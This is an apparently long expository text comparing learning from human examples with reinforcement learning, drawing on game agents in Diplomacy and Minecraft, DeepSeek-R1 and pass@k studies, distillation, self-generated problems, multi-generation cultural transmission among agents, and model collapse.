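The researchers tested the agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous human players. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The researchers acknowledge that 50 games per agent are too few to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The evidence that it was better than DORA is much stronger, because the difference between their average scores is nearly three times the statistical uncertainty in that difference.

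Starting from human play was again not enough, and human examples helped far more when they continued to influence the agent during RL. In a separate test against a mixed population of agents, DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that began from human games but was free to drift away from them scored 15%. Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, depending on the version. An older agent that only imitated people scored 6%. Human examples also had a continuing influence in StarCraft, but in Diplomacy they mattered because the agent could use them to predict what its partners would do.

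### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players collect materials from a world made of blocks and turn them into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Researchers have trained systems to get diamonds both with and without human examples, so Minecraft offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches outside board games.

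In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used human examples to train a system to play Minecraft. There is a lot of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't show which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. From 1,962 hours of these recordings, a network learned to infer the controls from the video, and it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. Inferring the controls was much easier than predicting what a player would do next, because the network could look at later frames as well as earlier ones.

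The researchers then used that network to label about 70,000 hours of web video and trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning. The policy learned to chop down trees and occasionally to build a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training with RL, the policy could make diamond tools, a task that takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

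RL from scratch had almost no chance of succeeding with these controls. A player must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. An untrained policy with a 50% chance of pressing it at each step would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or a billion billion. The imitating policy had been trained on thousands of examples of people doing this.

DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, as Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). It learns a world model from its own experience and improves its policy on futures that the model predicts, much as Silver and Sutton recommend. The researchers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, so they had not tuned the method to Minecraft.

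The researchers had, however, made the game easier to explore. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, and crafting an item took one action instead of a series of mouse movements through a menu. Blocks broke much faster, so breaking one no longer required 60 uninterrupted attacks. The program also received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, beginning with the first log.

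| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | About 70,000 hours of video, plus recordings of paid players | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Short list of actions, with one-step crafting |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Faster than normal |
| RL in the game | After imitation | From the start, for 100 million steps |
| Reported success | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games; a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% | At least one diamond in every training run |

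The results in the last row measure different achievements. VPT's percentages are how often a trained policy succeeds in one short game. In every run, DreamerV3 discovered how to get a diamond at some point in 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. A program could do that and still fail in most games. These results therefore don't show that either approach is more reliable. They also don't show that DreamerV3 replaced eight years of human video with two months of practice, because part of what VPT learned from video was how to operate controls that DreamerV3 never had to use.

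The comparison shows that a system can discover the long sequence of actions leading to a diamond without human examples, provided that the individual actions are manageable and progress brings a reward. To measure how much the examples contribute, researchers would have to train both systems with the same controls, rewards and amount of practice.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner and two colleagues, introduced Dreamer 4, which returned to using human recordings. It plays with the mouse and keyboard, and learns its world model from about 2,500 hours of the recordings that the VPT project had collected. It first imitates the players and then practises by RL inside the model, without playing the real game until the final test. It obtained diamonds in only 0.7% of hour-long games, but the method matters for robots and other systems whose early mistakes could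 be dangerous or expensive. The human recordings suggest good actions and are also the learner's only evidence of how the world works.

### When learning from scratch succeeds

A huge number of possible actions does not by itself make human examples necessary, and neither does a long game or hidden information. DORA learned two-player Diplomacy without human examples, although the game has more than 10²⁰ possible actions. Systems trained through self-play have also mastered Go, in which a game can last hundreds of moves, and poker, in which players hide their cards.

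The chance of early success matters much more. Self-play provides it automatically in Go because every game has a winner and the opponent is never too strong. In Minecraft, people provided it by simplifying the controls and rewarding intermediate steps. AlphaStar also played opponents at its own level, but without human examples it rarely found the long, coordinated strategies that would have made its victories informative. Balanced competition therefore isn't enough when small random changes to a poor strategy almost never produce a good one.

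Fast, safe and accurate practice also matters. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million training games because the games harmed nobody and the rules determined the exact result of every move. Where practice is slow or dangerous, a learner has to get more from each attempt, so human examples become more valuable, even if the learner could eventually manage without them.

More practice can overcome these difficulties in principle, but a learner cannot discover from it which of several equally good conventions other people have adopted. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however well their own language worked. To cooperate with people, they would have to learn English from them, through recorded examples or conversation.

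## Language models trained on text and then by reward

Language models learn English, and most of what they know about the world, by predicting text that people wrote. DeepSeek, for example, pretrained its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually comes next, and RL comes last. Developers often take the reward from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. But according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program can check the result instead in many reasoning tasks, and this is one reason RL became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which write out long working before they answer.

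DeepSeek left out the middle stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, introduced in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored, as they explain in the later *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

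The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (A further reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended.) Each answer then received an advantage,

A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

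If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. The young zebra finch appears to learn similarly, except that he compares each attempt with his recent average, while the model compares each of its answers with its other answers to the same question.

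If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten produces at least one right answer in 81% of groups. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, about one group in 625 contains a right answer. Standard RL therefore gets no signal from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

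GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model, and penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The penalty resembles the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play in StarCraft. But the DeepSeek team replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still move away from its pretrained behaviour, only more slowly.

Training used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The researchers tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with some of the improvement coming at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer during training, and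 the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the researchers gave it no examples of this during RL.

### What "Zero" leaves out

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from text. The "Zero" in its name means only that DeepSeek skipped training on example solutions between pretraining and RL.

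The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says that the pretraining data were web pages and e-books with a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include these deliberately. The supplement concludes that pretraining enabled the model to propose plausible solutions, and that RL could then identify and strengthen the good ones. This is what Patel meant by a prior that gets RL started.

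People also supplied the questions. The training set included about 26,000 mathematics problems, ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads, each with a reference answer. It left out proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. Patel, restating Sutton's case, called such collections "human furnished playgrounds". People had to write problems that the model could sometimes solve, whereas self-play in Go automatically provides an opponent of the right strength.

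### Why R1 added examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. For the released product, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore alternated two stages of training on examples with RL.

The team first had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on these examples, then applied RL with an additional reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the model's reasoning easier to read, which also matters for safety, but slightly reduced its performance. A second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement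 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A final round of RL also rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the larger set of examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
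| Final R1, after further RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The examples mostly improved the model's general usefulness. The final R1 beat R1-Zero by only about two points on AIME and did worse on a Chinese mathematics Olympiad (78.8 against 88.1) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). These results fit the team's suspicion that human patterns of reasoning can limit a model, but R1 also had to learn many other things, which may have affected its scores.

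The second row of the table shows how much a model can learn from its predecessor's solutions. R1-Zero took millions of attempts to raise its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9. Training the same base model on a few thousand edited R1-Zero solutions raised its score to 59.0, about 70% of R1-Zero's improvement, before it did any RL.

### Counting several attempts

R1-Zero's higher score could mean that RL taught it to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

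pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

After RL, the model scores four times as high as the base model when each gets a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when each gets ten or more. RL can cause this loss by concentrating probability on answers that have already earned rewards.

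Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern throughout their tests. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

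With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct solutions to six AIME problems that it had solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one with sound reasoning for five of them. Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because guessing almost never produces a program that passes all its tests.

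They also examined whether the base model might have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens in an answer, where p is the probability that the base model gives to each token. By this measure, the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems were about as predictable for the base model as its own most typical answers.

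This evidence is weaker than it looks, even apart from the small number of problems, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens and can hide one unlikely choice that the solution depends on. Suppose the base model gives that choice a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a 1,000-token solution. The model would almost never make the choice, but it raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%.

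Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also of limited use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Even if RL only makes a model use the abilities it inherited more reliably, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the first attempt is valuable. But Silver and Sutton hope that learning from experience will lead to discoveries beyond the human record, and for that, the number of problems a model can solve at all matters more.

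### Evidence that RL extends what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Like DeepSeek, they periodically replaced the reference model. The trained model succeeded on some of the puzzles where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at high k hardly improved or fell, as in Yue's results.

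*ProRL* is good evidence that the pattern Yue found does not hold for all RL. But it started from a model that had already been distilled on R1's solutions, not from a base model. Also, failing a few hundred attempts doesn't prove that a model could never succeed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL could take a model beyond its starting point by making it more reliable at smaller tasks it can already do sometimes, which it then combines into lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.2. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,125 attempts, so it has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, although it may never have earned a reward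 for that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend what a model can solve.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. In that sense every model can produce every solution, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts it would need. With a limit of 256 attempts, the five-step problem goes from mostly unsolvable to easy.

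### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular choices that account for the improvement. They took a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained a copy of it by RL. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy on the first attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write its own answers but replaced its token with the RL-trained model's favourite wherever the two models' favourite tokens differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 109%.)

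The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and surprisingly, just forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The word presumably leads the model to continue in the style of someone thinking a problem through, which few people would call a new mathematical skill.

The later replacements contributed more and are harder to explain as mere selection. When the researchers made the base model use its own most probable token at the same positions, it reached only 14.7%. They also sharpened the base model's probabilities without RL, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. Sharpening changes probabilities of 60% and 40% for two answers to about 84% and 16%, so it helps only if the model already gives the better answer a higher probability. It improved accuracy on an easier test but brought no consistent gain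 on AIME.

At least in this model, RL changed some existing preferences at a few decisive points rather than only strengthening them. The base model could write the other 96% of the solution itself, so most of what the solution required came from pretraining.

The experiment also supports Yue and colleagues' claim that RL training reduces variety. With 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Borrowing only a few tokens apparently preserved alternatives that full RL training had suppressed. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and their main model was small and still failed most problems, so the proportions could differ in larger models.

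### Inherited habits of reasoning

If pretraining determines what RL can reinforce, the same RL should produce different results in models that were pretrained differently. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 36 from 2, 7 and 50 by calculating 50 − 2 × 7.

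They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training. Afterward, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already tended to check its results and to go back when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did either. They also looked for two other habits, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target.

To test whether the missing habits explained the difference between the two models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small number of example solutions that displayed them, then repeated the RL. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the right habits. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical text that the researchers had selected and rewritten to display these habits.

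The researchers changed the habits and observed the effect, which gives much better evidence than just comparing two models. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and two small models, but it shows that a model can inherit a method rather than a set of answers. Llama needed examples of how to search, and then learned through RL to use that search to get right answers. Karpathy hoped to separate general procedures from facts in much the same way.

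The result also gives a reason to doubt that well-filtered text makes the best training data. A model trained only on finished proofs would see correct steps but little checking or backtracking. The supplement to the DeepSeek paper similarly criticizes human example solutions for often omitting these parts of the reasoning.

However, a model has to learn when to stop and check as well as how. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for its base model, but the fixed rules they tested for inserting such words did not reproduce the benefit of the RL-trained model's choices.

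### Fine-tuning against RL

Example solutions can teach a model a habit, but the model may also learn the examples too literally. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One of the tasks was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

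Before further training, the model solved 11.5% of the games under the new rule. RL raised the score to 15.0%, while fine-tuning the same initial model further on example solutions lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the researchers changed the directions from compass points to left and right. RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%.

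Yet even here, RL depended on fine-tuning. RL failed when the researchers applied it directly to the original model, because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to produce answers that the program could check. Fine-tuning taught the model what form its answers should take, so that RL could then improve their content.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the difference to the training examples. If every example states that face cards count as 10, the model can imitate the solutions perfectly without using that statement, so it may not learn to apply a different rule. When the training examples had varied instructions and included worked reasoning, fine-tuned models handled new rules about as well as RL-trained ones, and sometimes better.

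This criticism is persuasive, since a pupil who had only seen one rule would probably make the same mistake. The experiments of Chu and colleagues show that narrow examples are risky, but they don't establish a general weakness of imitation. Somebody has to think of the variations in advance, and RL doesn't remove that need altogether, because a model that sees only one rule during RL may not learn to read the rule either.

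### A teacher that grades every token

Like other forms of behavioural cloning, supervised fine-tuning gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. RL provides this practice, but it may give only one reward for an answer of thousands of tokens.

On-policy distillation combines the student's attempts with detailed marking. The student writes an answer, and a stronger model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student then receives for each token a score of

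log π_T(a|s) − log π_S(a|s),

where π_T is the teacher's probability for token a after text s, and π_S is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is +0.6. An answer of 5,000 tokens thus provides 5,000 scores. The method works much like DAgger, with a teacher that never gets tired of correcting the learner.

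The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared RL with on-policy distillation, starting from the same student model. RL raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, drew attention to this comparison in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) and obtained similar savings in computation in its own experiments.

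These figures cover only the transfer of knowledge to the student and exclude the training of the teacher, which itself learned through RL. Distillation is clearly more efficient when a good teacher exists. But it does not train the student to favor methods that the teacher rates as unlikely, so developers still need RL, or something else, to surpass the best teacher.

Yue and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a small model gains more from inheritance than from discovery. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the base model it started from at every number of attempts they tested, whereas RL had helped only when the model was allowed a few attempts. Distillation gave the small model lines of reasoning that it was unlikely to find by itself. R1 could find them partly because it started from a much larger base model.

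### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek's method still depends on people to write problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed this dependence by having one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short computer program, an input and an output. The model sees two of the three and must work out the third, for example by predicting the program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. A computer then runs the program to check the answer.

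The model earns a reward for proposing problems that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. If it solves a problem in a fraction q of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − q, or 0 if it never solves the problem. For example, a problem that it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. The model therefore keeps moving towards harder problems.

This training used no problems written by people, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 points. Versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained about 6 and 13 points. The improvement in mathematics is more interesting because the models practiced only programming.

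All these models had already learned to program from human text. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* means that training after pretraining used no human problems or solutions, so the experiment supports self-discovery as a second stage. Larger models also gained more, as one would expect if self-discovery works better for a learner that starts with more ability.

### Attempts to start without human text

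In 2026, researchers tried to replace part or all of pretraining. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and Kumar (2026) trained models first on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and then on text. Using 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6% in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. The patterns helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of text used for the same preliminary stage. Something in the patterns evidently prepares a network for language, but the models still had to learn language itself from text.

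*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit shrinks as the amount of text grows. It also compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation when only 100 million tokens of text are available, a setting where artificial data should help most. Training repeatedly on the same text worked better than every artificial curriculum tested.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human text for training. Their system trains two networks, both starting from random weights. The first writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The second learns to predict what the programs output when they are run, one byte at a time, as a language model predicts text.

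The first network learns by RL. Its reward measures whether learning from a program's output would move the second network in the direction it has been moving recently. Output that the second network has mastered hardly moves it, and noise moves it in unrelated directions, so both earn little. The researchers had considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but this would also have rewarded random noise, which is unpredictable and teaches nothing.

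The first network soon found programs that produce recognisable mathematical sequences. A program for the Fibonacci numbers had appeared by round 512, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The second network also became better at predicting English text, images and speech, even though it had trained on none of them. Its error on each fell with the amount of computation C according to

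L(C) = E + AC^(−α),

where E is a floor that more computation cannot remove, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. It could also learn simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, from examples in its prompt.

Human data still had a small role, because the researchers used errors on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. A network can get better at predicting the next byte of English and still be far from able to use the language. On text and code, the system did worse than a network trained on artificial grammars designed by people.

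Cowsik and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for human text. They distinguish general structure, such as repetition and nesting, from what they call contingent information, which is true of one particular world but might have been otherwise. A system might discover general structure from computation alone, but it must get contingent information from the world which that information describes. It could learn the habits of seals, which are contingent, by observation. The meanings of English words and the conventions of Diplomacy players are also contingent, but a system has to get them from people.

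## Experiments with populations of artificial learners

A machine could also get contingent information from another machine that already has it. To learn by watching, it must notice the other machine, follow its actions and remember them afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) presented an agent that learned to do this through RL. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) gave the full account.

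### Learning to follow an expert

The agent moves around a simulated landscape that contains several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for a wrong one. The right order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, and it changes in every episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the cycle is right one time in twelve. During training, the agent often shares the landscape with an expert, a simple program that knows the order.

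The agent sees only where the expert goes, not the controls the expert uses, so it has to work out its own movements, like a young finch listening to his tutor. But its reward comes from the spheres, not from copying the expert, so it can gain by doing better than the expert.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent depended on the expert with the formula

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E,

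where E is the expert's score and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that can follow but not remember has a CT of 0.75. One that follows and then continues perfectly after the expert disappears has a CT of 1, and one that does equally well without an expert has a CT of 0.

In a small landscape with four spheres, the agent at first wandered and scored little. CT then rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, and towards 1 as it learned to remember. Finally, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to try visiting the spheres in different orders by itself until it found the right one. It became more efficient than the expert, which always went through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

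An agent that trained without an expert never reached this stage. It lost points for wrong guesses, so it learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing. Demonstrations therefore got RL started in this experiment, as Patel says pretraining does for language models. The demonstrations came from a program, but people had written that program and given it the answer.

The agent also scored nothing if the researchers removed either its memory or an extra training signal that rewarded its network for predicting the expert's position. Without that signal, it treated the expert as background noise. If the expert was always present during training, the agent learned to follow but not to remember, so the expert had to come and go. In landscapes with hills and obstacles, the agent also needed tasks that became harder as it improved.

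To check that the agent was copying the expert, the researchers varied the direction in which the expert demonstrated the cycle. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed matched the direction it had seen. The agent could also learn from recordings of a person, although these all came from one member of the team. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground.

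These results partly support Sutton. The agent had no built-in imitation process and learned to imitate by trial and error, because imitation led to reward. But it did need a built-in tendency to pay attention to others, which Bhoopchand and colleagues compare to human infants' interest in faces and in how living things move. Copying may well be a small addition to trial and error, as Sutton says, but in this task the agent made no progress without copying.

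The agent also relied too heavily on the expert. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating the mistake after the expert had gone. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to check them. The researchers suggest training with unreliable experts as well.

### Passing knowledge down several generations

Learning from one expert passes knowledge on only once. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) let agents learn from earlier agents over several generations and compared them with agents that learned alone for one long lifetime.

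The experiments used three tasks. In Memory Sequence, an agent must discover a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits by guessing the next one. Goal Sequence is a two-dimensional task similar to the sphere task, in which the agent sees only the nine squares in front of it and must visit goals in an order that doesn't repeat. The third task is a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which the agent must find a short route through a set of cities without being able to see all their locations.

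Knowledge accumulated in two ways. For accumulation within context, the researchers trained a network and then froze its weights. Each generation was a copy with a blank memory, which it filled over a few trials. For accumulation within weights, each generation was a network that trained from random weights in the presence of the previous generation.

Each generation saw less of its predecessor as it learned. In trial k of K, counting from 0, an agent could see the previous generation with probability

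p = 1 − k/(K − 1).

Over four trials, an agent's chance of being able to watch the previous generation was 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Each agent therefore did its last trial alone, and the next generation watched that trial. When knowledge accumulated in the network's weights, the chance fell from 100% to 0% in the same way over a whole training run. The agents received the ordinary task reward and no reward for copying.

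| Task | Within context | Within weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Better than one lifetime of equal total experience | One inheritance was enough to beat a lifetime five generations long |
| Goal Sequence | Better than one lifetime | Better than one lifetime of equal total experience |
| Travelling salesperson | Better than a lifetime one generation long; agents trained for longer lifetimes failed to learn | Two generations beat a lifetime five generations long, with little improvement afterwards |

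It isn't obvious why dividing the same experience among generations should help. In the in-context version of Memory Sequence, each digit has three possible values and a trial ends at the first mistake. An ideal learner with a perfect memory would get about three digits right in its fourth trial and about one more in each trial after that. It would do equally well no matter how the trials were divided into lifetimes. Tessler's chains of people did about as well as lone players with the same number of lives, as one would expect from this reasoning.

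The advantage of generations must therefore come largely from a weakness in how these networks learn alone. Cook and colleagues identify this weakness, at least for learning within weights, as primacy bias, in which a network that trains for a long time settles too early on habits it formed at the start. A new network starts without those habits and can still learn from its predecessor's successes. They tested this explanation by resetting the last two layers of a lone learner's network to random values during training. This helped, but combining resets with inheritance helped more than either alone, so inheritance did more than supply a fresh start.

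The comparison also somewhat favors the generations. The budget counts one agent per generation, but each generation had three to eight agents learning in parallel, and in some experiments the next generation watched only the best of them. For accumulation within context, the researchers had also trained the network alongside experts that could see the answer, but the lone learners had no such help. The results for accumulation within weights are better evidence because no expert took part.

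The experts in this preliminary training made deliberate mistakes, as Bhoopchand and colleagues had recommended. On Memory Sequence, agents that had trained with very accurate experts later accumulated less because they had relied on copying and had not learned to explore, so they could add little to what an imperfect predecessor knew. Agents whose experts were too random never learned to copy. In behavioural cloning, by contrast, better demonstrations normally produce a better policy.

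Goal Sequence required more accurate experts, though still imperfect ones, because finding and following another agent is hard to learn. Scores in that task still typically dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the agents had little or no chance to follow anyone. A fixed schedule for withdrawing help is crude, and the researchers suggest that agents could instead learn when to copy and when to explore.

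### Training on another model's text

Language models can learn from one another at a much larger scale, because developers can train a new model on text that an older one generated. If nobody checks the text, knowledge can disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a hunting technique, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that none mentions the technique. The successor then cannot learn the technique or pass it on. If the technique survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. In the simplest version of this process, only one kind of document eventually remains.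 Real networks add further errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations still learned some of the task but predicted real articles less well. Their text became more typical overall but also included strange passages that the first model would never have written. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

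The experiment probably exaggerates how fast variety disappears in ordinary use, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favoured common text from the start.

A developer also has no reason to throw away the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether it matters if each generation's new data replaces the old data or is added to it. They trained small language models from random weights on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when new data replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved when the data accumulated. This held even though the original stories made up only a fifth of the accumulated data by the fifth generation.

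Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers trained other models on generated datasets that grew at the same rate but contained no original stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the original data and the amount of data mattered.

A simplified linear model explains the difference. In generation i, the new error counts in full if the data are replaced, is divided by i if the generated dataset keeps growing, and is divided by i² if the original data are also kept. The table shows the sum of these errors, with the first generation's error set to 1.

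| Method | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with a growing generated dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Add to the original data | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

The last total cannot exceed 1.65, however many generations there are. Image models did worse than this limit suggests. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments on pictures of faces, errors still grew slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

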